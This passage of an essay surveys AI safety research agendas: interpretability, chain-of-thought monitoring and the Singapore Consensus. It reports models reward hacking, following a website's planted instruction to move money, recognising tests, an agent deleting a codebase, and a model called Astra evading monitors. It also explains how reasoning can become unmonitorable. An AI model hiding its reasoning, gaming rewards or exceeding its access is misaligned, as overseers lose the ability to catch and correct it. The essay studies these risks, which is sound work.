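Neither survey ranks its problems strictly, but Casper and colleagues separate tractable problems from fundamental ones, which helps researchers see where effort might be wasted. They class finding raters who better represent the public as tractable, but capturing a diverse society's values in a single reward as fundamental, so developers should expect to need more than better human feedback.

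Sharkey and colleagues give less guidance of this kind, although they set out to discuss which directions the field "might benefit most from prioritizing". They criticize sparse autoencoders at length but leave open whether researchers should repair the method or abandon it, and their own groups soon gave different answers.

### DeepMind loses confidence in sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, a DeepMind team including Smith, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and Nanda published disappointing results from a test of whether sparse autoencoders helped detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2, one of Google's open models. Their baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labeled examples, adds up the results, and classifies the request as harmful if the total is high enough.

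The autoencoder version could use only a few latents. The team expected this to help with unfamiliar requests, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other sources, some disguised with jailbreaks absent from the training set.

The linear probe was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar requests. Classifiers with five or more latents came close to it on familiar examples but did worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Retraining the autoencoders on chats helped but did not close the gap.

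The autoencoders were useful in one respect. They revealed that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and the team removed these differences before the comparison. The team acknowledged that this was slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because the linear probe might otherwise have learned to rely on them.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They tested classifiers under difficult conditions, such as scarce data and wrong labels, and in each condition an ordinary statistical method did better on average than the autoencoders. The team included Nanda and MIT's Max Tegmark, who both co-wrote the interpretability review. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team wrote that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but that promising results had repeatedly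 disappeared once they found a strong enough method to compare against.

DeepMind's team deprioritized basic research on sparse autoencoders. Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disputed their reading of the evidence. He argued that even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce classifiers that work better on new examples. The team's experiment tested whether classifiers benefit from depending on only a few concepts, and a negative result would count against interpretability in that setting rather than against autoencoders in particular.

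Marks has a point about the experiment, but it does not undermine the decision much. A member of DeepMind's team replied that the harmful-intent result was just one of several reasons. Other attempts at practical tasks had also failed, and the few successes seemed niche or contrived. If autoencoders were as large an advance as people had hoped, finding uses for them should have been easier. The team still thought they were worth keeping for exploring puzzling model behavior.

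### From full understanding to practical goals

Nanda came to doubt more than one method. In 2025 he said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective. The interviewer, Wiblin, summarized Nanda's view as a belief that the field's most ambitious vision, a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking, was probably dead.

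At the end of November, Nanda (2025) announced in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that DeepMind's team would no longer aim for a complete understanding of models. It would instead choose problems that matter for safety and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are concrete tests that stand in for the real goal. One of his examples came from Anthropic, where researchers studying Claude's awareness of being tested found that steering, a simple technique that adds a chosen direction to the model's activations, worked better than complex ones. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team recommended trying the simplest methods first, including reading the model's chain of thought, and designing new ones only if those failed.

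A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that the people behind the most important breakthroughs, such as Newton and Darwin, could almost never have said in advance how their work would be useful. This is a fair warning against demanding quick results from every project, though the team did leave room for curiosity-driven work, provided that researchers set a time limit and eventually tested their findings on a proxy task. The team was also making a claim about the next few years, and a theory that takes decades to become useful may come too late for the systems it was meant to make safe.

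### Circuit tracing and parameter decomposition

Anthropic's interpretability team kept trying to reverse engineer its models. In March 2025, at almost the same time as DeepMind's negative results, it published two papers on circuit tracing, with Lindsey and Batson among the authors. The method uses transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output instead of reconstructing its input. Researchers replace parts of the model with transcoders, then trace which latents influenced which others on the way to an answer.

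When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found latents that seemed to represent Texas as a step between the question and the answer, "Austin". When they replaced these with latents for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This kind of intervention can show that an explanation is wrong, but here the result supported it. However, the team said the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

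In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (August 2025), researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode Research reported on replicating and extending circuit tracing with open models. DeepMind had moved away from sparse autoencoders, but its staff evidently still helped check a competitor's related method.

Sharkey himself chose another direction, attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights instead of its activations. He posted about it on 25 January 2025, four days before announcing the review. The pieces must add up to the original weights, each should be simple, and any one input should need only a few of them. This responds directly to the objection that autoencoders leave the mechanisms unexplained, although the first experiments used only toy networks. By June he had left Apollo for Goodfire, according to episode 41 of the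 podcast AXRP (2025). The journal version of the review, published that September, encourages the field to explore very different approaches and gives parameter decomposition as an example.

Some of the review's authors still defend sparse autoencoders. In the blog post *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga, apparently Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR AI, calls them the best attempt so far at finding the concepts a language model uses, even though they did not help him at all in his own interpretability research.

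### Can a broad list steer a field?

All of these directions fit the review. DeepMind's experiment was a check against a practical task, Anthropic's circuit tracing addressed representations that span several layers, and Sharkey's new method was an alternative way to decompose a network. The review did very well by the definition of uptake used here, but the match is poor evidence that it influenced the authors, because a list this broad would have matched almost anything they did next, including opposite decisions about the same method.

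The timing suggests that the review mostly did not cause researchers to move away from sparse autoencoders. Sharkey had developed his alternative before it appeared, and DeepMind's team attributed its decision to its own experiments and those of other researchers. The review may have done more for newcomers, who could learn from one document what experienced researchers considered unsolved. It also recorded the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders before DeepMind publicly turned away from them, and its authors included staff of two labs that used them.

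In 2026 Schmidt Sciences, which had funded the 2025 review, invited proposals on a much narrower subject, methods for detecting and reducing deceptive behavior in AI models. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026), a notice to the university's researchers, describes the program as a pilot. According to *New RFP on Interpretability from Schmidt Sciences*, applicants could request between $300,000 and $1 million for projects of one to three years. The 2025 review had already included monitoring models for dangerous reasoning as one of several applications, but the new funding gave researchers a financial reason to choose it over the others.

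## The chain-of-thought monitorability paper (2025)

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues recommended chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an automated system reads a model's reasoning and flags signs that the model intends to misbehave. The developer can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or look at it more closely. Korbak and colleagues called this opportunity "fragile" because ordinary decisions about training and design could make the reasoning unreadable or let models do without it. Neel Nanda co-wrote the paper, and his team at DeepMind later recommended simple methods such as reading a model's chain of thought.

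### Who wrote it, and why

The equal first authors, Tomek Korbak of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research, both worked outside the labs. The three equal senior authors, Bowen Baker of OpenAI, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind and Vlad Mikulik of Anthropic, came from competing labs. In a recorded talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak says he and Balesni wrote the paper and the other three advised them.

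The other 36 authors appear in two alphabetical groups of 18. DeepMind employed 11 of the 41 authors, OpenAI six and Anthropic five. Joshua Saxe was the only author from Meta, and David Luan was the only one from Amazon. All 41 authors signed as individuals, but some were senior enough to influence what their employers did, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind.

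The paper lists four "expert endorsers" separately: Samuel Bowman, who led Anthropic's half of the 2025 joint evaluation; Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto; John Schulman, a co-author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"; and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Schulman was then at Thinking Machines and Sutskever at Safe Superintelligence, two start-ups with no authors on the paper, so the endorsements extended its support to more of the industry.

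Baker told TechCrunch (2025) that readable reasoning "could go away in a few years" if people did not concentrate on it, and described a position paper as a way to attract research and attention before that happened. The paper did get attention, including in Fortune, where Nolan (2025) reported that researchers from rival labs were "sounding the alarm".

In his talk, Korbak gives a more personal reason. He says that ten years earlier, researchers had expected AI agents to reason in long lists of numbers that nobody could read. Instead, developers ended up with models that learn from human language and reason in it. He considers this lucky and wants the field to take advantage of it while it lasts.

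### Why hard problems force a transformer to write

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which are networks of stacked layers. A transformer produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, information passes up through the layers once, and each layer does a limited amount of work. A layer can use what lower layers computed for the current token and earlier ones, but not what higher layers computed. A result from the top can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it as a token and then reads that token.

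Suppose a transformer has 4 layers, each layer can do one step of a calculation, and a problem has 12 steps, each needing the result of the step before. On its first pass, the model reaches step 4. It has to write down the result, read it back in and continue to step 8, then do the same to reach step 12. It therefore writes at least two intermediate results before the answer. A model with L layers would need at least n/L − 1 intermediate results for a problem with n such steps. Real layers don't divide their work so neatly, but they face the same kind of limit.

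This shows that the model must write something, but not that people can understand it. In principle, a model could give ordinary words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly don't, because they first learn from a great deal of human writing and tend to use words as people do. They call the combination of these claims the *externalized reasoning property*: on sufficiently hard tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand it. The need for working memory comes from the transformer's design, while readability comes from training and could change with further training.

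The researchers expect many of the worst harms to require this kind of reasoning. For example, to copy itself off its developer's computers unnoticed, a model would probably have to plan ahead, and a monitor could read the plan. But they leave open whether the most serious harms require it. An agent that already controls something important might need only one bad action to cause serious harm. Even on a hard task, the written reasoning might be harmless while the incriminating part stays inside the network.

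### Needing to reason aloud, and tending to

Models also write out reasoning that they don't need. Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish the *necessity* of writing out reasoning, when a model cannot do the task otherwise, from the *propensity* to do so even when it isn't necessary.

By 2025, monitoring had revealed misbehavior by models and problems with tests, but nobody knew how much this depended on models needing to reason in text and how much on their tendency to do so. Models wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting flaws in their reward. One explained that it was transferring money because a website had told it to. Models' reasoning also showed when a model recognized a test, or when it failed because of a bug in the test.

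A chain of thought with nothing incriminating in it is weak evidence that a model is safe if the model could do the harmful task without writing out its reasoning. It is stronger evidence, though still not proof, if the task is too hard to do without written reasoning.

Korbak argues that researchers have overstated the unreliability of chains of thought by testing models on problems they could solve without one. On such problems, the written reasoning can have little to do with how the model reaches its answer. He cites work by METR and DeepMind suggesting that the reasoning becomes more faithful as tasks get harder. This is a good answer to pessimism based on easy tests, but it also means that monitoring becomes less useful as models learn to solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning.

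### Four ways to lose readable reasoning

The simplest threat to monitorability is more reinforcement learning. If developers reward only correct answers, nothing in the reward keeps the reasoning readable. In earlier experiments, models trained this way sometimes drifted away from normal English. Scaling up the training might have the same effect on much more capable models.

Developers might also train the reasoning directly, for example by rewarding a model for keeping it short, following a certain style or avoiding offensive content. Training would then favor reasoning that meets these criteria as well as reasoning that helps the model find the answer, so the reasoning might become a less accurate record of how the model reached its decision.

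Training can affect a model's reasoning even if no reward depends on it directly. The same part of the network may produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training answers to look good can change the reasoning too. People who see the reasoning may let it influence their ratings of the answers. If developers use a monitor to find cheating and then fix the flaws that allowed it, they could also, over many training runs, favor models whose cheating the monitor doesn't detect.

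The remaining danger is a different architecture, which Korbak calls "probably most worrying". A model that sends information through the same layers repeatedly would not need to write down its intermediate results, an approach researchers call latent reasoning. In the earlier example, a 4-layer model could run through its layers three times and finish all 12 steps without producing a word.

### What the authors asked for

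Korbak and colleagues ask researchers to work out how to measure monitorability and when it is good enough for a developer to rely on. A monitor's accuracy alone does not determine this, because a monitor that raises many false alarms can still be useful if the model can easily try again. They also want to know which kinds of training reduce monitorability, whether models can hide their reasoning on purpose, which architectures would keep at least some of the reasoning visible, and how to build better monitors, such as ones that ask the model questions about what it is doing.

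"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" asks developers to build effective evaluations of monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability fell during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. A developer that chose an architecture whose reasoning nobody could monitor might explain the decision in the system card.

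"Chain of Thought Monitorability" takes no position on whether companies should show a model's reasoning to users. It notes that users could notice problems and report them, but that a company whose model displayed embarrassing thoughts would be under pressure to train the model to make its reasoning look safe.

The researchers were open to training on a model's reasoning. They thought it plausible, though "far from clear", that this could make models much better aligned, in which case a small loss of monitorability might be worth accepting. They recommended monitoring only as an addition to other safety research.

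These reservations are reasonable, but they make the requests easy to satisfy. A developer can release a model that is much harder to monitor and still comply, as long as it measures the loss of monitorability, publishes the result and considers it before release.

In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability* turned much of this into recommended norms for the industry. It went further on some points, advising developers, all else equal, not to train reasoning to "look nice" and to prefer architectures that need a written chain of thought for long reasoning, at least until interpretability provides similar insight. The Forum also said it would not recommend publicly disclosing the reasoning. But it added that other considerations might override its advice, so these norms are not binding either.

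### The tests that labs built

DeepMind published a measure of monitorability in October 2025. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) cites the July paper's call for standardized evaluations. Two of its four authors, Scott Emmons and Rohin Shah, also co-wrote the July paper.

The researchers used a language model to score each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for *legibility*, whether the user can follow it, and for *coverage*, whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. A chain in a foreign language could therefore score 4 for coverage and 0 for legibility. They scored only correct answers to hard questions, because a chain of thought for an easy question may have little to do with how the model found the answer.

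To check the scoring, the researchers damaged good chains of thought, for example by encoding the text or removing an important step, and confirmed that the relevant score fell. They then tested five models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored over 99% for both legibility and coverage. The Chinese model Qwen3 scored lowest, at about 97% and 95% respectively.

These results are reassuring about ordinary behavior on academic problems. They provide little evidence about a model that tries to deceive its monitor, and Emmons and colleagues warn that the measure cannot replace tests for such deception. Because the team needed access to the raw reasoning, it could test Google's models and openly available ones but not the closed models of OpenAI or Anthropic.

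In December 2025, OpenAI tested monitorability more directly by checking whether a monitor could answer questions about what a model had done. In some tests, the monitor had to judge whether a hint or other addition to the task had influenced the model's answer. In others, it had to identify the steps in the model's solution or predict a property of the outcome, such as whether the model had cheated on a programming task.

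OpenAI's main score multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor flags by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches all the cheating but clears no honest work, so it scores zero.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reported that models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer, and that reinforcement learning at the largest scales then in use did not seem to reduce monitorability much on average. On some tasks that needed less reasoning, however, the chains of thought got shorter during training and monitorability fell.

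OpenAI also found that a smaller model could match a larger one by reasoning for longer, and would be easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation this requires a "monitorability tax". A developer that takes the July paper's request seriously has to decide how much of it to accept.

### What appeared in system cards

OpenAI later released data and code from these tests so that other developers could report comparable results. It also added results to the system cards of older models, including o3 and GPT-5, which gives readers the earlier scores they need to interpret new ones. This is close to a recommendation in the July paper.

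In his talk, Korbak welcomed that system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun to discuss monitorability. Publishing results from a shared test would be a bigger step. By the time of the talk, two labs had built different measures, and a high score for legibility does not show that a monitor can catch cheating.

### Graders that should not see the reasoning

OpenAI had a rule against training on the chain of thought well before the July paper. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that the company hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first public reasoning model, to protect that reasoning from training pressure over the long term. He acknowledges that hiding it also made it harder for competitors to train their own models on it, but says this commercial motive was secondary. Outsiders can't easily check which motive mattered more, because either one would have led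 OpenAI to hide the reasoning.

OpenAI did not always follow the rule. It disclosed that automated graders had accidentally seen the chain of thought during some of the reinforcement learning for recent models. OpenAI argued that this had not damaged monitorability, and an outside review, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agreed. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, a co-author of the July paper, contributed substantially to the review. The July paper did not ask for such disclosures, but without this one, nobody outside OpenAI could have known that the reasoning had been exposed to training pressure.

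### GPT-6 Astra becomes harder to monitor

By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had reported a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with previous models. The main comparison is with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Most of the decline in ordinary conditions came from shorter reasoning. Astra more often left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed, and sometimes wrote almost nothing. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, the difference largely disappeared in several tests but remained in others. On some health questions, for example, information the researchers had added changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning suggested it had reached them independently. Astra was also better than Sol at avoiding detection in adversarial tests.

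The UK AI Security Institute tested how well Astra could solve competition mathematics problems without a chain of thought, rating each problem's difficulty by how long it takes people. Astra could solve about half of the problems that take 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. Even so, an increase of more than eightfold weakens the argument from necessity, because many problems that once required written reasoning may no longer require it.

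Astra also had more control over its written reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had described models' lack of such control as reassuring. Six months later, the UK institute found that Astra followed instructions about its reasoning in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for Sol, though Astra's control weakened over longer stretches. The institute could still generally understand Astra's reasoning, but the style was compressed and more phrases were unclear.

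OpenAI reported that monitors that could see only Astra's actions did better than they had with Sol. The monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice covers both actions and reasoning, and the company extended it to all use of Astra with tools. But actions do not reveal every kind of misbehavior. If a model does poor safety research, for example, its actions alone may not show whether it failed or held back on purpose. Monitors with access to everything still generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

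### Why it happened

On 1 September, two days before Astra's release, The Information reported that OpenAI had used "recurrent depth", a looped design like the one described above, in part of the model. In a Fortune article on the reaction, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future ...*, Jeremy Kahn (2026) reported that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said they had limited the technique so that the reasoning stayed legible. Pachocki promised to share more about the architecture later.

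In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain why Astra has more control over its reasoning than earlier models, and fairly confident that graders put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought. It found that control increased along with the ability to work without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning made the increase especially large, unlike in earlier models. The December finding about reinforcement learning therefore does not seem to be a reliable guide to newer models.

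Pachocki gives broader reasons for the decline. He says models now mix reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. This resembles the indirect pressure that he and his co-authors described in 2025. He adds that models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning and much more capable when they don't write any reasoning out.

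The four dangers listed in 2025 mostly involve choices that a developer could avoid, such as training on the reasoning or adopting a new architecture. If OpenAI's account is right, general progress was enough to cause much of the decline. Korbak and colleagues had anticipated this in their limitations section rather than in the list, writing that fewer tasks would require written reasoning as models became able to do more complex reasoning internally.

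### Did OpenAI weigh the loss?

OpenAI evidently considered the result before releasing Astra. It justified the release on the grounds that Astra did better than Sol in alignment tests and was more likely to respect security and safety restrictions. The July paper recommended this kind of holistic judgment.

But good test results can't fully replace monitoring, because monitoring is partly a way to find out whether a model's good behavior in tests is genuine. Apollo Research, Balesni's organization, also tested Astra before release. At one reasoning setting, the model expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

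OpenAI also says that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that alignment carries over to unfamiliar situations. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* notes that the company did not explain how it might define the limit. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether a future model crosses it.

Several of the July paper's authors reacted publicly. Korbak, who had since joined OpenAI, said he was "deeply worried" by the trend and that monitoring had "no good substitute now", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. He said the company would investigate the causes and try to reverse the trend. Greenblatt responded to the report about recurrent depth by calling it possibly the worst development for AI safety to date. He had led Redwood's investigation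 of the Hugging Face break-in, and said a lack of readable reasoning would have greatly undermined it. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on LessWrong, monitoring will no longer be able to do its present job in about a year.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who also co-wrote the paper, was more concerned about other companies. He told Pachocki that they might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard with careful technical specifications. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. With savings that large, a company that gives up the technique to preserve monitorability may fall behind competitors that use it.

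Micah Carroll of OpenAI called for labs to agree on shared bounds for this reason. Pachocki wants company commitments to become widely mandated safety standards, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies. In 2025, he and his co-authors asked only that each developer weigh monitorability in its own decisions.

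## The Singapore Consensus (2025 and 2026)

The Singapore Consensus was started by a government, whereas the papers described so far were started by researchers at labs, universities and non-profits. On 26 April 2025, Singapore hosted more than 100 people from 11 countries for an exchange on AI safety research. It held a second exchange on 18 and 19 May 2026, with people from 13 countries. Each meeting produced a list of research priorities. The Singapore AI Safety Institute (Singapore AISI) published the first in May 2025. The second, Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), is dated July.

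### Who drafted it and who commented

In 2025, a planning committee of eight academics prepared a consultation draft. The committee included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Max Tegmark of MIT, and Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute, the draft drew on the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review chaired by Bengio and backed by 33 governments. It also drew on existing research agendas, including some from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the labs' published priorities shaped the text before their employees commented on it.

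The 2026 edition revises the 2025 text. Its steering committee had 14 members, including all eight from the 2025 committee. Chris Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum, was one of the new members, having been an ordinary contributor the year before. None of the 14 lists an AI company as an affiliation, though Zhou Bowen comes from the Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute. The Forum represents several American AI companies, so Meserole was probably the closest they had to a representative on the committee.

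Singapore AISI names three lead writers: Stephen Casper, by then at Harvard, who also co-wrote the interpretability review; Sören Mindermann of Cambridge; and Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization. A secretariat of seven ran the process. Four came from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singapore government agency, two from Concordia AI, and one from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. Few other AI safety documents have had a secretariat that included both Chinese and American organizations.

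The organizers sent the text to every participant and revised it over several rounds in response to written and in-person comments. They mention no vote and don't explain who decided when comments conflicted, though it was presumably the lead writers and the committee. The easiest way to settle a dispute in a document like this is often to soften a sentence or add a topic, which may be one reason both editions cover so much.

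### American and Chinese companies on one list

Both editions list contributors with their employers. All of them spoke as individuals. The table shows those who worked for large AI developers.

| Company | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Adam Kalai, Johannes Heidecke | Katherine Lee |
| Anthropic | Erik Jones | Matthew Jagielski, Gabriel Nicholas |
| Google DeepMind | Dennis Duan, Noah Goodman, Jong Lee, Anu Sinha | Mary Phuong |
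| Meta | Elizabeth Hilbert | Summer Yue |
| Microsoft | Vidhisha Balachandran, Besmira Nushi | Tori Westerhoff |
| xAI | Dan Hendrycks | None |
| Alibaba | None | Liu Dapeng |
| Ant Group | None | Yang Xiaofang |
| ByteDance | None | Sunny Yuqing Sun |
| Huawei | None | Xiao Yajun |

In 2025, the Chinese contributors came mostly from universities and research institutes, such as Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Lab. In 2026, four large Chinese companies had at least one contributor each, while the number from American companies fell from 11 to six. Nobody from DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers, contributed in either year. Company staff were fewer than one in ten of the 2026 contributors but a majority on Korbak and colleagues' paper, so the Singapore Consensus is much less a paper by rival labs.

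*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) distinguishes coordination, in which parties acknowledge shared views or agree to pursue the same goals separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. The Singapore Consensus is coordination, since nothing in it commits Huawei and OpenAI to run an experiment together.

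Cooperation of this kind was more common among researchers than among governments. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the country whose researchers most often co-wrote AI safety papers with Americans. The American and Chinese governments first held a dedicated meeting on AI in May 2024. A research agenda with no policy recommendations for either government was probably one of the easier documents for people from both countries to sign.

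### What "consensus" means here

*Strengthening global AI Safety*, a commentary apparently by the hosts, describes the first edition as the "shared priorities" of over 100 experts. But in the conclusion of the second edition, Singapore AISI acknowledges that not all contributors agree on how to prioritize the research, though it was encouraged by how much they did agree. So the consensus is mainly that these topics deserve work, and doesn't extend to which ones to fund first.

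The organizers also made agreement easier by leaving out hard questions. They excluded policy research and didn't claim that their definitions were better than others. When discussing the risk that people lose control of AI systems, the Singapore AI Safety Institute simply quoted the International AI Safety Report, which found that some experts consider this implausible within several years and others consider it likely. People with either view can support research to find out who is right.

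This kind of agreement is useful, but a reader can't tell how fully the contributors agreed. The 2026 conclusion mentions "productive points of discussion" on some disagreements without identifying them. The published text also doesn't show whether, for example, the contributors from Alibaba and Anthropic disagreed about a paragraph.

### From three parts to four

The 2025 edition has three parts and follows the principle of defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that the failure of one need not lead to disaster.

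- *Risk assessment* is about how severe and how likely a harm is. It includes tests of models, studies of how people use them, and secure ways for outsiders to examine a model without stealing it.
- *Development* is about building a system that behaves as it should. Its authors separate validation, which asks whether a specification is what people need, from verification, which asks whether the system meets it. A chatbot could perfectly meet a specification that rewards it for pleasing users, and still harm them.
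- *Control* is about watching a system after release and intervening when it misbehaves.

In 2026, Singapore AISI added a fourth part on societal resilience, which the first edition had covered in a single paragraph. Growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention would sometimes fail, so researchers also needed to study how society could notice harm, limit it and recover. Its priorities include faster repair of security flaws and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a pathogen. Not all of the material is new, because the organizers moved a long section about tracking AI systems and AI-generated content from the part on control.

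The second edition gives much more attention to open-weight models, whose numerical parameters anyone can download. Singapore AISI puts them three to 12 months behind the best closed models. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can use a filter to block requests for help with a weapon, but someone who downloads a model can remove the filter and retrain the model to comply.

One partial remedy is to remove dangerous material before training begins. The Singapore Consensus cites an experiment in which filtering text about biological hazards out of the training data made a model over ten times more resistant to relearning that knowledge than methods applied afterward. Even the best techniques for making a finished model "unlearn" something withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. The Consensus also points out that open models spread power more widely and are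 easier for outsiders to study, and it doesn't conclude that developers should stop releasing weights. Meta and Alibaba have both released such models, so their employees might have found it harder to support a text that mentioned only the dangers.

The problem of models recognizing tests also became a higher priority in 2026. In 2025, a passage about the theory of idealized agents mentioned that a model may behave differently in a simulation, but by 2026 this was a practical problem. Singapore AISI cites Apollo Research's tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model so often mentioned being tested that Apollo could not treat the results as reliable evidence of alignment. The suggested research includes removing clues that reveal a test and giving outside testers enough access to detect when a model has noticed one.

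### What disappeared, and what sounds less confident

| Subject | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Metrology, the science of measurement | Own heading, aimed at precise and repeatable tests | No heading |
| Corrigibility, whether a system lets people correct it or shut it down | Own heading | No heading in the main report |
| Model organisms, models with a deliberate flaw for testing safety methods | Own heading, with a survey that found too little work on them | No heading |
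| Distillation, training one model to imitate another | Own heading, on how to prevent harmful uses | No heading |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Allows researchers to assess a model's internal reasoning "uniquely" | Unclear how much practical value it adds |
| Scalable oversight, using weaker systems to supervise stronger ones | Several promising approaches | Similar approaches, with a warning that they may increase risk |
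| Mathematical safety guarantees | Own heading, "Guaranteed safety by design" | Shorter, with a note that current methods are not practical for the most advanced systems |

The organizers give no reasons for the omissions. Distillation is the most intriguing one, because methods of preventing it would help companies with closed models keep competitors from copying them. A wish to shorten the text could explain all the omissions, since several topics without this commercial importance were also dropped, so the removal of distillation does not show that the new Chinese contributors objected to it. The editing was a little untidy, as the overview of the development part still mentions methods for making precise changes to a model, although the section about them is gone.

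The change on interpretability is easier to explain. By the end of 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team had given up on fully understanding models. Singapore AISI now wants researchers to find out whether new techniques have practical advantages over simpler ones. The second edition also adds some older ideas in a new form, such as studying a model's behavior using methods from psychology.

The Singapore Consensus warns that better scalable oversight can also be used to justify building systems that people cannot monitor themselves. Developers already use AI to check the safety of other AI, and nobody has verified that the systems doing the checking are aligned. This warning is more pointed than most of the text and directly concerns what the labs do, which is some evidence that the process did not remove everything a company might find uncomfortable.

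The second edition is also a little better at helping readers choose which research to prioritize. Most of its sections begin with a short summary of what has changed, what the methods can do and where they fall short. The executive summary lists three urgent priorities: growing misuse, open-weight models, and systems that resist oversight. A separate guide for policymakers groups the research into seven areas, such as child safety and cyberattacks. But the three priorities cover most of the field, so a funder who can afford only a few projects would still have to make almost all the choices without guidance.

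Singapore AISI doubts in its conclusion that scientific progress is even the main bottleneck, although a research agenda normally implies that it is. It says that some prominent incidents of the past year were ones that researchers had known for years how to mitigate, and that market incentives were not enough to prevent them. Raji and Dobbe had made much the same complaint about "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The contributors therefore ask governments for stronger incentives and more reporting by developers, even though AI policy is officially outside the document's scope.

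### Ten principles for agents

The 2026 exchange also produced a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, systems that can act with little supervision. It is closer to a good-practice guide than a research agenda. Singapore AISI says the report draws on information from leading developers about how they handle these risks, academic research, and rules in the United States, China, Singapore and the EU. Its ten principles cover the stages from an agent's design to its use.

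| Stage | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design and development | Least privilege, traceable identity, auditability |
| Testing and deployment | Validated deployment, adversarial resilience, multi-agent stability |
| Operation and monitoring | Runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility, human oversight |

Several of these come from ordinary computer security. Least privilege, for example, means giving a program only the access it needs for its task. The main report describes an agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025. With read-only access, the agent could not have done this, however badly it misunderstood its instructions. Interruptibility, the ability to stop an agent while it is working, would help only if somebody noticed in time.

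Singapore AISI notes that some of the ten principles already have tools that work across different companies' products, while those for groups of agents are still a subject of research. Responsibility is divided among those who build the model, those who deploy it and those who run the computers, so no single company can follow all ten on everyone's behalf. Singapore has an economic interest in this because the organizers regard doubts about agents' reliability as one of the main obstacles to their adoption.

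### Areas of mutual interest

Both editions argue that some safety research is worth sharing even with competitors, and call it an "area of mutual interest". They compare this to how Boeing and Airbus cooperate on safety information while competing for sales. In 2025, the Singapore AI Safety Institute defined these areas as research and information that developers would find it in their own interest to share widely. The 2026 definition requires only that collaboration has minimal downside risks.

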